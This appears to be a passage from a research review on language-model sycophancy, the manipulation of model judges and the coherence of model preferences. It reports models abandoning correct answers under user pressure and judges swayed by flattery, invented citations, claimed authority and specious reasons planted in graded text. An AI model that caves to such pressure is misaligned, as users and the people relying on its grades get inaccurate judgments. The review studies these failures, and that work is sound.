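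To look for a mechanism shared by sycophancy and responding to reliable sources, Shapira and colleagues set 1,000 of the billions of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to zero in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, choosing them using only examples of sycophancy. On new questions with the same kinds of pressure, Llama's rate of giving in fell from 57.4% to 37.5%. When a reliable source endorsed the right answer to a question Llama had got wrong, the shift toward that answer also fell, from 6.14 to 2.86 in log odds. Scores on unrelated tasks barely changed. The two behaviours therefore share part of a mechanism, but probably not all of it, because only about a third of the weights were the same when the researchers selected them from examples of reliable sources instead.

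It is much less clear that this applies to moral judgments. With the weights removed, Llama still reversed 28% of its verdicts on Reddit quarrels under pressure, down from 33%, and the removal had no consistent effect on flattery or excessive validation. Sycophancy about facts and about values may need separate remedies.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to keep right answers when a user objected without evidence, then tested whether the models still corrected wrong answers after reading a reference note. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also used neutral evidence 53.7 points less often. On questions about lesser-known people and things, the same kind of training reduced giving in by 41.9 points and slightly increased the use of evidence.

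The training made models give in less in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and Ma and colleagues report a trade-off in 9 of those 12. Their definition of a trade-off is broad enough to include a case where one measure of updating fell by 3.0 points while the other rose by 0.1. Training for both goals at once still left a trade-off in 7 of the 16 combinations, so the conflict is common but not inevitable.

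Before any extra training, the models were also less likely to use a note if the user presented it as their own view. This framing lowered the average correction rate by 7 to 15 points, depending on the model. So a model can give too much weight to a user's unsupported opinion and too little to evidence the same user provides.

### Compliance asymmetry

Kim and Flanigan, who pushed nine models both toward and away from an answer key, collected 972,000 responses. They used 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, all with two options. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios with labels based on human judgments. Before each question, the researchers added an expert or majority endorsement of one option, in a note worded at one of three strengths. Their main measure is compliance asymmetry:

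A = beneficial compliance rate / harmful compliance rate

The beneficial rate is the share of initially wrong answers that a model corrects when the note supports the right answer. The harmful rate is the share of initially right answers that it abandons when the note supports a wrong one. A model with A above 1 is easier to correct than to mislead.

Under the strongest notes, the average beneficial and harmful rates were 40.2% and 31.8% on factual questions, and 36.8% and 37.1% on moral ones. The ratio A, calculated for each model and then averaged, was 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. Factual A ranged from 3.26 for GPT-4o to 0.75 for Qwen3-14B, and was below 1 for three of the nine models. Models with more factual knowledge tended to have a higher factual A (a correlation of 0.82), but there was no such pattern for moral questions.

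Prompting changed how often the models complied on moral questions, but not how selectively. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning first raised compliance with both harmful and beneficial pressure to about 51%. Telling the models not to conform to outside opinion without evidence lowered compliance to 16.3% for harmful pressure and 17.2% for beneficial pressure. Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models are "direction-blind" on moral questions, meaning they can't tell pressure that improves an answer from pressure that makes it worse.

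#### What an uninformative answer key would do

The conclusion depends on the moral answer key, and the models' first answers matched that key about as often as guesses would (50.3% on average, at most 53.4%).

Every note that counts toward A opposes the model's first answer, so it points away from the key when that answer matches the key and toward the key when it doesn't. If the key is unrelated to the model's views, these two groups of questions are random samples of the same answers. Both rates then measure how often the model switches when someone endorses the other option, and A will be close to 1 however discerning the model is.

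Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and has good grounds for 800 of its answers but not the other 200. Under pressure, it gives up 5% of the well-grounded answers and 60% of the others, so it is highly selective. The table shows how this model would score against answer keys of different quality.

| Questions the key gets right | Model agrees with key | Harmful rate | Beneficial rate | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
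| 100% | 80% | 5.0% | 60.0% | 12.0 |
| 90% | 74% | 6.5% | 43.1% | 6.6 |
| 70% | 62% | 10.3% | 25.3% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 1.0 |

The model behaves identically in every row. With a key that is right half the time, its selectivity disappears from the results.

#### Do the robustness tests help?

Kim and Flanigan considered whether the models were simply unsure about moral questions. Among answers given with a probability above 0.9, the harmful rate was 41.2% on moral questions, compared with 19.3% on factual ones. But they give no beneficial rate for these answers, so the check can't show whether the models changed them selectively. It also doesn't test the answer key, because a model can be confident in a view that has no relation to the labels.

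The paper's second check kept only questions on which at least seven of the nine models gave the same first answer. On these questions, A was 0.94 for moral questions and 1.77 for factual ones. The paper's counts imply that these models' first answers matched the key on 78% of the remaining factual questions but only 51% of the remaining moral ones. Removing the questions on which models disagreed therefore did not fix the problem with the key.

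The same counts show that the models weren't guessing independently. About 1,350 of the 2,000 moral questions passed the filter, compared with about 360 expected from independent coin flips. The models shared either a view of the cases or a habit of answering a certain way, and the answer key didn't correspond to either. Separating the results by expert and majority endorsement, or combining all three strengths of wording, also gave an A close to 1 for moral questions, but those checks used the same labels.

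#### Scores on ETHICS elsewhere

Other studies suggest that 50% is unusual. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, which Kim and Flanigan also used. On the benchmark's English questions, the models scored 0.93 out of 1 for commonsense, 0.92 for virtue, and 0.77 for both justice and deontology (duties and valid excuses). Kim and Flanigan drew their moral questions from these four categories.

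Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, test more directly whether the labels relate to anything in the models. They used versions of Llama 3.1 without chatbot training and searched for the set of labels that was most coherent according to each model, without showing it the human labels. The 8B model's labels matched the benchmark's on 86% of commonsense questions and about 80% of deontology and justice questions. The 70B model's labels matched on about 94% of deontology and justice questions. ETHICS also excludes scenarios on which human raters disagreed, as Alizadeh and colleagues explain, so its labels are far from random.

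The results for OpenAI's models are similar. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (2023) reports 96% accuracy on individual justice questions and 92.5% on deontology. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart of the benchmark, reports 94.3% for GPT-4o and 91.4% for GPT-4o-mini on commonsense questions. Both models scored about 48% on the mix of moral questions in Kim and Flanigan's study.

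The question format may explain some of the gap. In *DecodingTrust* (2023), GPT-4 scored 58.8% on deontology without worked examples and 94.0% with them. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* shows a clearer sign of a format problem. As the researchers changed the strength of an intervention on a model's internal activity, its scores stayed at 49.7% on deontology and 50.1% on justice, while its virtue score was mostly above 80%. A model that gives the same answer to almost every question would produce constant scores near 50% on a balanced set.

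But a format problem with deontology and justice would not by itself lower the average over four categories to 50%. Kim and Flanigan rewrote the questions as choices between option A and option B, and that step may have introduced an error, such as reversed labels in some categories. Whatever the cause, the moral A of 1.04 is not good evidence that models are direction-blind.

The total amount of switching doesn't depend on the answer key, so it is still useful. Across both directions, the strongest notes overturned roughly 34% of factual answers and 37% of moral ones, a much smaller difference than the harmful rates suggest. The harmful rates differ more because on factual questions they cover only answers that match the key, which models tend to hold more firmly, while on moral questions they cover an almost random half of the answers. Unexplained endorsements changed many moral judgments,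 but not many more than factual ones.

### Tests that need no answer key

A researcher can examine how a model's judgment on a contested question responds to reasons without deciding which judgment is right. One test compares a strong and a weak argument for the same side. A strong argument for the library might be that an existing bus already serves the proposed route, and a weak one that the library would be near a popular café. The strong argument should move the model further toward the library. People who disagree about which project to fund could still agree on which argument is better. The researcher can keep the two arguments similar in length and tone so that the model isn't just responding to a longer or more confident text.

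Shifts in log odds suit this test better than flips, which would miss smaller changes. DuET-PD's comparison of evidence with repetition is similar to this test, but it used questions with known answers and had no human ratings of how strong the appeals were.

A second test gives the model an equally good argument for each side and changes only which project the user supports:

user effect = log odds of "bus line" when the user supports the bus line − log odds of "bus line" when the user supports the library

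If the model chooses the bus line 70% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, the user effect is 1.25. The effect should be close to zero, though perhaps not exactly, since the user's opinion may be weak evidence. Attributing the opinion to another resident, as Atwell and colleagues do with their third party, would show how much of the effect is specific to the user. The two arguments don't have to match perfectly, because the model reads both in each conversation, so a small difference in their quality largely cancels out.

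This test does not suit questions about what is better for the user personally. Researchers also need to run it alongside the comparison of strong and weak arguments, because a model whose judgments never changed in response to anything in the prompt would have a user effect of zero.

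## Models that grade text written to persuade them

A model judge often assesses text whose author wants a good verdict. Suppose the city asks the backers of the bus line and of the library to apply for funding, and a model grades the applications. Each group gains from a high grade, so it may add sentences that make its application sound better without giving a reason to fund the project. Students have the same incentive when a model grades their essays.

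Model judges usually work in one of three ways. In single scoring, the judge gives one text a number. In pairwise judging, it picks the better of two texts, though its choices across several pairs may not form a consistent ranking. With a rubric, the judge assesses each text against a list of criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, and software can combine the results.

### Position, length and authority

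Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that model judges favoured answers because of their position or length, or because the judge had written them. The next year, Guiming Chen and colleagues found that fake references swayed both models and people. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reviews this work and repeats many of the tests on newer judges. Each judge chose between a better and a worse answer, and the researchers measured how often its choice flipped, after subtracting the noise floor.

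Position bias has almost disappeared from the newer judges. Among the older judges, swapping the two answers changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21% of GPT-4o's beyond the noise floor. For five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figure was at most 6%. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that the bias persists in some judges that read images as well as text.

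The effect of length now depends on the judge. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, while all five newer judges tended to judge the better answer less favorably when the researchers padded it. This may not be a fault, since the better answer was better mainly because it was clearer, and redundant phrases reduce clarity. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that some judges preferred padded answers, while a Claude judge preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all the judges chose the complete one in 88% to 100% of cases. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no length bias in 21 judges, but only for one pairwise set-up.

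Invented citations still change the verdicts of 2026 judges. The direction of the change is clearest in typed decision models, a new type of judge that returns a probability for each allowed verdict and writes no text. These models marked down answers that had an invented citation. A typical one picked the better answer 66% of the time when neither answer had a citation, 81% when the worse answer had one, and 41% when the better answer did. Some penalty is reasonable because the citations could be implausible. For example, one answer about young birds came with an invented quotation from Nelson Mandela about leaving the nest.

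Claims that most people preferred the worse answer had little effect on the 2026 language models, but they swayed five of the eight typed decision models. Qwen3.8-27B changed 6% of its verdicts beyond the noise floor, while two decision models built on it changed 26% and 27%. Under several cues, a typical decision model's probability also moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of prompts without changing the verdict. These shifts matter if a developer uses the probability as a score in training.

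### Persuasive sentences in flawed mathematics

The test of claimed majorities put the claim after both answers. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead put the persuasion inside the text being graded. They took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors in calculation, logic or notation. Fourteen judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without persuasive language. Because the mathematics was the same in both versions, the scores should have been the same.

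The seven strategies draw on Aristotle's three modes of persuasion. The researchers class consistency and majority as appeals to reason; flattery, reciprocity and pity as appeals to emotion; and authority and identity as appeals to credibility. None of the seven, including the two classed as appeals to reason, gives a reason to think the mathematics is right.

The table shows the average change in score across the six benchmarks for the four judges in the main results.

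| Strategy | What the added text does | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Says the judge has approved similar work | +2.4% | +4.0% | +4.9% | +1.7% |
| Reciprocity | Asks for fair treatment in return for effort | +2.1% | +2.6% | +2.6% | +1.6% |
| Identity | Says approval fits the judge's role | +1.5% | +1.1% | +4.6% | −0.1% |
| Authority | Says an expert checked the solution | +1.4% | +0.9% | +4.6% | −1.0% |
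| Flattery | Praises the judge's insight | +1.1% | +0.9% | +0.5% | −1.1% |
| Majority | Says most people agree | +1.4% | −0.4% | +0.6% | −4.5% |
| Pity | Mentions hardship or limited ability | +0.8% | −1.7% | −1.2% | −1.8% |

The largest increase among these judges was 8%, when an appeal to consistency raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on 40 competition problems from 3.88 to 4.19. That increase is small compared with the judge's other errors. Without any persuasion, the model gave the flawed solutions average scores of 3.9 to 4.4 out of 5, although some credit was fair because the score also covered clarity and completeness.

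Hwang and colleagues report an average score increase for every strategy, including 1.41% for claims of majority support and 0.89% for appeals to pity, but these averages include only cases in which the score rose. Averaged over all 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, claims of majority support lowered scores by 0.7% and appeals to pity lowered them by 1.0%, while appeals to consistency raised them by 3.2%.

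The researchers also conclude that all 14 judges are vulnerable. That seems too strong for GPT-4o-mini, whose scores rose by at most 0.5% on average under any strategy and fell by 2.7% under claims of expert or majority approval. Larger models were not reliably less vulnerable. The consistency strategy raised scores by 3.7% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 8.5% for the 3B version, 7.9% for the 7B, 2.4% for the 14B and 4.0% for the 72B.

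GPT-4o gave solutions lower scores when they claimed majority support. The claim did not make the mathematics any worse, so the lower scores don't show good judgment, even though the solutions were wrong. A judge that marks down solutions for such claims might also mark down a correct solution whose author truthfully mentions that a teacher checked it. The study used only flawed solutions, so it can't show whether GPT-4o would do this.

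The study also didn't test a neutral sentence as a control, so some of the smaller changes may have come from adding any text at all. Lukassen and colleagues did include such a control, a note saying that one of the assistants was a software engineer, and it changed about 4% of a typical decision model's verdicts beyond the noise floor.

#### Pairs, combinations and warnings

Hwang and colleagues ran three further tests with Qwen2.5 14B. In the first, the model compared two solutions to each of 100 problems in both orders, and persuasive language was added only to solution A. A's win rate was 36% without persuasion and rose to 40.5–42% under five of the six strategies with published results. The sixth, pity, left it almost unchanged at 35.5%.

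Most of A's extra wins came from ties. With the consistency technique, A's win rate rose by 6 points, the share of ties fell by 5.5 points, and B's win rate fell by only half a point, so the persuasion mainly changed verdicts in close cases. The researchers stress that A sometimes overtook B, but B had led by only 41% to 36% before the persuasion.

Combining strategies had a larger effect. Using consistency and identity together raised scores by an average of 7.8%, about twice the sum of their separate effects. This was the largest increase among the 21 possible pairs, so chance may have exaggerated it somewhat, but the other pairs in the published top ten also had clear effects on every benchmark.

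In the last test, the researchers told the judge to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the solution. This instruction reduced the effects of appeals to consistency and pity, but not those of appeals to identity and reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason before grading tended to increase the scores further, because the judge often repeated the persuasive language in its justification. The test used a single benchmark, on which no strategy had raised the original score by more than 1.8%, so it is weak evidence about how well a warning would work against a strong effect.

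### Two advocates before one judge

Persuasion is legitimate in court, but the judge has to decide who should win the case, not whose argument is better written. Suttle and Lillis used 15 split appeal decisions, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of every case, producing 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words each. In each experimental trial, one of 20 judge set-ups read the facts and two opposing arguments by different advocates.

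Each advocate appeared at random on either side, so a judge that ignored the arguments would have favoured each advocate about half the time. The measure of persuadability for a pair of advocates was

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials between them. The stronger advocate's win rate is 0.5 + p₂. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, it ranged from 58% to about 70%, depending on the judge. For the most unequal pair, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it ranged from 63% to 90%.

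The table also includes results from the follow-up trials for six set-ups. These trials reversed the order of the parties or used only one advocate, who argued for the side that the judge had rejected when deciding without arguments. The judge saw this advocate's argument either in a new conversation or as a reply to its verdict.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's wins, most unequal pair | Verdict changed when order reversed | Verdict changed by one-sided argument, new conversation | Verdict changed by one-sided argument, as a reply |
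|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, long reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, long reasoning (3.1 Pro in the follow-ups) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72% | 35% | 75% | 90% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5-nano seemed the hardest to persuade when two advocates argued, but a single argument changed its verdict 82% of the time. It also changed 58% of its verdicts when the order of the arguments was reversed, which is close to what random choices would produce. Its verdicts probably seemed stable because it couldn't compare the arguments. Gemini rarely changed its verdict in any of the tests, so its verdicts more likely reflected its own assessment of the case.

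Some of the verdict changes after reversing the order were probably noise. When Gemini 3.1 Pro decided the cases repeatedly without arguments, it gave its more common verdict 92% of the time. Two such runs would differ in roughly 8% to 15% of cases, so the 11% in the table may not be an effect of order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its more common verdict 97% of the time, so two runs would differ in 3% to 6% of cases, well below the 18% in the table.

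Claude Sonnet 4.5 was five times as likely to change its verdict when the argument came as a reply. Earlier debates over Reddit quarrels had shown the opposite pattern in GPT-4.1, which was hard to persuade once it had answered. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, because an argument sent as a reply looks like a user disagreeing with Claude. The effect should matter less when two advocates argue, since there is no single user to agree with.

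A judge that changes its verdict after a challenge may be giving up whatever it said first, or it may be moving toward the answer the challenger prefers. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) describes a way to tell these apart by choosing the challenger's preferred answer independently of the judge's first verdict. The challenger then sometimes argues for the answer the judge already gave, and a judge that simply abandons challenged answers will move away from it.

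#### What made a legal argument work

Part of the stronger advocates' advantage seems to have come from legal content. Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against itself, giving only one side a summary of the arguments from the real case. The informed side won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, with win rates of 51% to 68%. Only the largest difference was statistically significant on its own, but all eight differences are unlikely to have favored the informed side by chance.

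When the two sides made different numbers of arguments, the side with more won 55% to 59% of the time before the four Qwen judges but 43% to 45% of the time before Gemini 3 Pro. Submissions that relied mainly on a law's wording did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. Persuasion may not explain this difference, since advocates may turn to a law's purpose when its wording is against them.

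Two law graduates also read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair supporting the same side of a case, and said which argument was more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently rated GPT-4o least persuasive, but neither graduate did. The model judges may have responded to features that lawyers consider unimportant. But the graduates' ratings are weak evidence on this question, because the two agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs.

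### Arguing against one's own view

Arguments that a judge rates highly do not always win. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They first asked each model for its own view, then had it argue for and against that view. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates. Separately, GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments that the same debater had written for opposite sides.

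GPT-5-chat rated all four debater models' arguments as clearer and more relevant when the models argued against their own views. It also tended to rate those arguments as offering more evidence and attacking the opposing side more. Yet the models won more often when they argued for their own views.

The researchers suggest that arguing against its own belief may take a debater more effort and produce more elaborate text, as lying can in people. A simpler explanation for the wins is that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared many of the debaters' views. It chose the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of repeated trials, depending on the format, even though the debaters changed. If it already agreed with a debater's own view, that side would win more often even with weaker arguments. The two results also come from different judges, so they do not show that a single judge can recognize the better argument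 and still rule against it.

### Separating content from claims about merit

If an application shows that a bus line duplicates an existing route, the judge should take that into account, but it should give no credit for a statement that the application is well reasoned. A claim such as "an engineer checked the passenger forecast" falls in between, because it could be useful evidence if the city can confirm it. In mathematics, a capable judge can check the steps itself, so an expert's unexplained approval should count for very little.

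Most of these tests cover only part of this distinction. Hwang and colleagues varied the claims but never improved the mathematics, so a judge that gave every solution the same score would have looked perfect. The legal study varied the quality of whole arguments, which mixes content with style. Lukassen and colleagues came closer by adding a test in which the verdict should change. When they ruined the reasoning in the better answer but kept its conclusion, the probability that a typical decision model gave to that answer fell by 0.83. However, one of the ruined answers used unicorn horns and a riddle of the Sphinx to work out the price of a pen, and noticing such an obvious error does not show that a judge could catch a plausible one.

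Plausible but bad reasons sway models more than boasts do. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as referees in a tabletop game. The referee had to decide whether a player's action was risky enough to need a dice roll. Players benefit when no roll is needed, because the action then succeeds automatically. The facts and the action stayed the same, but the player either described the action plainly, claimed to be skilled, played down the risk, or gave a plausible but bad reason why it would work.

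| Referee | Plain description | Claim of skill | Risk played down | Specious reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.7% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 19.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.7% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 17.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 3.3% | 9.4% |
| Average of all 22 | 3.6% | 9.6% | 6.8% | 17.1% |

The figures show how often the referee wrongly let the player skip a roll. Claims of skill had no overall effect on Claude Sonnet 5, but specious reasons made it about ten times as likely to make this mistake. The opposite mistake, demanding a roll for a routine action, was rare in all the models, at an average of 0.08%. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, so newer models were not reliably better.

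Some of the "specious" reasons may have been relevant. In one of the paper's examples, a player says a wall will be easy to climb because its bricks have rough edges, and rough bricks do help a climber. The referee was instructed to rely only on the stated facts, so accepting this reason was still an error in the game, but it is weaker evidence that the model could not tell a good reason from a bad one.

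A fuller test would compare library applications with a strong and a weak reason, and also add a claim of expert approval to a copy of each. Suppose the judge gives these scores out of 5:

| | No claim | Claim of expert approval |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reason | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Strong reason | 4.0 | 3.8 |

The stronger reason raises the score by an average of 0.7, while the claim raises it by an average of only 0.1. The claim's average effect is small because two faults partly cancel out. The claim raises the weak application's score by 0.4 and lowers the strong one's by 0.2. Researchers would miss the penalty if they tested only weak applications, and most of both effects if they reported only the average.

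## Whether a model's comparisons fit together

A model can answer each question the same way every time and still give answers that are inconsistent with each other. Suppose the city considers a third project, a swimming pool, and the model judges the bus line better than the library, the library better than the pool, and the pool better than the bus line. Each judgment could be defended alone, but no ranking of the three projects agrees with all of them. The judgments form a cycle, which violates transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

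Cyclic preferences can lose a person money through what philosophers call a money pump. Someone with these preferences who would pay a little for each improvement could swap the pool for the library, the library for the bus line and the bus line for the pool, and end up with the original project and less money.

Three comparisons can turn out in eight ways, and two of the eight are cycles, so a model that answered at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Random variation also creates cycles in a model that has a clear ranking. If each answer follows the ranking with probability p, the chance of a cycle is

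p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

A model with a consistent ranking of three items can still produce a cycle, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, if its answers are noisy. If it independently picks the higher-ranked item in each pair with probability p, the chance of a cycle is p(1 − p), which is 9% when p is 0.9. That chance falls almost to zero if the researcher asks each question many times and compares the majority answers, so a cycle rate is hard to interpret without the number of repeats.

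People sometimes produce cycles too. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) summarize research that found people's violations mostly involve options of nearly equal value, and that gross violations are rare once researchers allow for random variation.

### Cycles in model judges

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) measured how often model judges produced cycles when comparing long answers to the same question. The cycle rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well below the chance rate of 25%. By the formula above, a judge with a perfect ranking would produce these rates if it randomly departed from that ranking in 5%, 14% and 19% of its comparisons, respectively. The rates therefore show that the judges' verdicts are unreliable, but not that the judges lack a ranking.

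Position bias is another source of cycles. A judge that always picks the first answer will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if the answers appear in those orders. If the orders are random, this judge produces a cycle a quarter of the time, as often as a judge that flips a coin. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that position bias was a key factor in its judges' cycles. It also reports that showing every pair in both orders reduced cycles more than randomizing the order did, at least for the stronger judges.

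Some leaderboards rank models by having a judge compare each one with a single baseline model. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that if the judge's verdicts form cycles, the ranking can change with the choice of baseline. Comparing every model with every other avoids this dependence on the baseline, but the number of comparisons then grows with the square of the number of models.

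### One scale for every outcome

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single scale could account for a model's preferences over a wide range of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions, including "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation", and asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer.

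The researchers summarized the answers with a utility model, a set of numbers fitted so that higher numbers predict which option a model chooses. Theirs follows a proposal that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone made in 1927. Each option x has an average value μ(x), but its value on any one occasion varies around that average with variance σ²(x). The model chooses whichever option has the higher value at that moment, so

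P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the bus line has an average value of 1.0, the library has 0.4 and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(0.6), and the model chooses the bus line 73% of the time.

With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly. The fitting procedure therefore works in rounds:

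1. The researchers ask about a random selection of pairs, in both orders, usually ten times per prompt.
2. They find the averages and variances that best match the answers.
3. They look for new pairs whose fitted averages are close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons so far.
4. They ask about those pairs, fit the numbers again and repeat.

They then checked how often the model usually chose the option with the higher fitted average. They tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models, all released in 2024 or earlier. The fitted averages predicted choices more accurately for larger models, which were also more decisive. Cycles became rarer as model size increased and fell below 1% in the largest models.

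This is a real regularity, since random answers to thousands of pairs would not fit any scale. But many of the comparisons were easy. Nearly everyone would rank a fall in poverty above a kayak and a kayak above an asteroid strike, and so would a model that has learned what people generally consider good. The average cycle rate can therefore be low even if the rate is much higher among outcomes that are close in value.

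Later evidence on scale is mixed. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models and found that more capable ones produced fewer cycles on questions from Quora (a correlation of −0.67, or −0.60 after excluding models with strong position bias). On GDPval, a set of work tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. The researchers prefer the results with every model included, on the grounds that a model that contradicts itself is incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for someone who has to rely on the answers. The cause still matters to anyone who wants to know whether the model has an underlying ranking, because averaging across both presentation orders can remove a position bias but can't create a stable preference.

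#### Order effects as indifference

Mazeika and colleagues did average the two orders, arguing that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always giving the same letter. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" when it seemed indifferent.

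Averaging turns these answers into a 50–50 split, and the utility model then predicted other choices much better. This supports the idea that the models had no strong preference in those cases, but it doesn't show that they were exactly indifferent. A constant bias toward "A" would also hide a small preference, and averaging would still improve the fit.

### From coherent choices to values

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". Their case has roughly these steps:

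1. If preferences over a finite set of options are complete (every pair has an answer, which may be a tie) and transitive, then a set of numbers can represent them.
2. The preferences of large models are nearly complete and transitive.
3. So a set of numbers represents the preferences of large models well.
4. If such numbers represent a system's preferences well and predict what it chooses, the system has values.
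5. So large models have values.

Step 1 is a mathematical theorem, and step 4 is the most doubtful. A model that knows cities' populations will also give answers that fit a single scale when asked which of two cities has more people, but that doesn't mean it values large cities. Whether answers fit a single scale is therefore a separate question from whether that scale measures value. Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence that fitted utilities guide behaviour, since the largest models picked their highest-rated option in over 60% of open-ended questions. However, the utilities may not hold under other tasks.

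Step 2 is an empirical claim, and a low cycle rate is a weak test of it. Researchers have since applied stricter ones.

### Inconsistency without a cycle

Suppose a model prefers the bus line to the library 80% of the time, the library to the pool 70% of the time, and the bus line to the pool 60% of the time. Its majority answers contain no cycle, because they all fit the ranking bus line, library, pool. But the 60% is odd. Since the model usually prefers the library to the pool, it should prefer the bus line to the pool even more often than it prefers the bus line to the library, which is more than 80% of the time.

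These answers violate strong stochastic transitivity. The condition says that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then

P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C)

In the example, the last probability should be at least 0.8. If all three projects had equal variance, Thurstone's formula would predict 0.91.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this condition on seven open models. The models compared every pair in four sets of 50 items. They chose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger city, or the isotope with the longer half-life. The questions used four wordings and presented the items in each pair in both orders.

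The researchers measured how far the answers fell short of the condition and simulated how large the shortfall would be if each model had one ranking plus random noise. The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly every combination of model and task. It remained significant in all of them when the researchers held the wording and order fixed, so mixing different prompts can't explain it. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

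Chawla and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that this rules out any single scale with random noise, including Thurstone's. Their test assumes that every item is equally noisy, while Mazeika and colleagues let the variances differ. If the pool's value fluctuated much more than the values of the other two projects, the formula could produce 0.8, 0.7 and 0.75, which violates the condition. It couldn't produce the 0.6 in the example, because with independent noise the last probability can't fall below the smaller of the other two. The formula also couldn't produce a cycle in the underlying probabilities, which GPT-OSS 20B appears to have.

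#### Several rankings in one model

A mixture of rankings could explain such answers. Suppose the model ranks the projects as follows on different occasions:

| Ranking | Share of occasions |
|---|---|
| Bus line, library, pool | 50% |
| Library, pool, bus line | 20% |
| Pool, bus line, library | 20% |
| Bus line, pool, library | 10% |

Each ranking is transitive, but together they produce the probabilities in the example, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Elections can fail in the same way, since voters with individually consistent rankings can produce a cycle when they vote on pairs.

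Chawla and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, with up to five rankings:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^(−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ))) ]

Here πₖ is the weight of ranking k, θᵢₖ is the score of item i in that ranking, and αₖ is the share of choices that are coin flips. The table shows the effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. It leaves out Qwen 2.5 14B because its fit on the moral task was unreliable.

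| Model | Whom to sacrifice | Which city is larger |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.1 |
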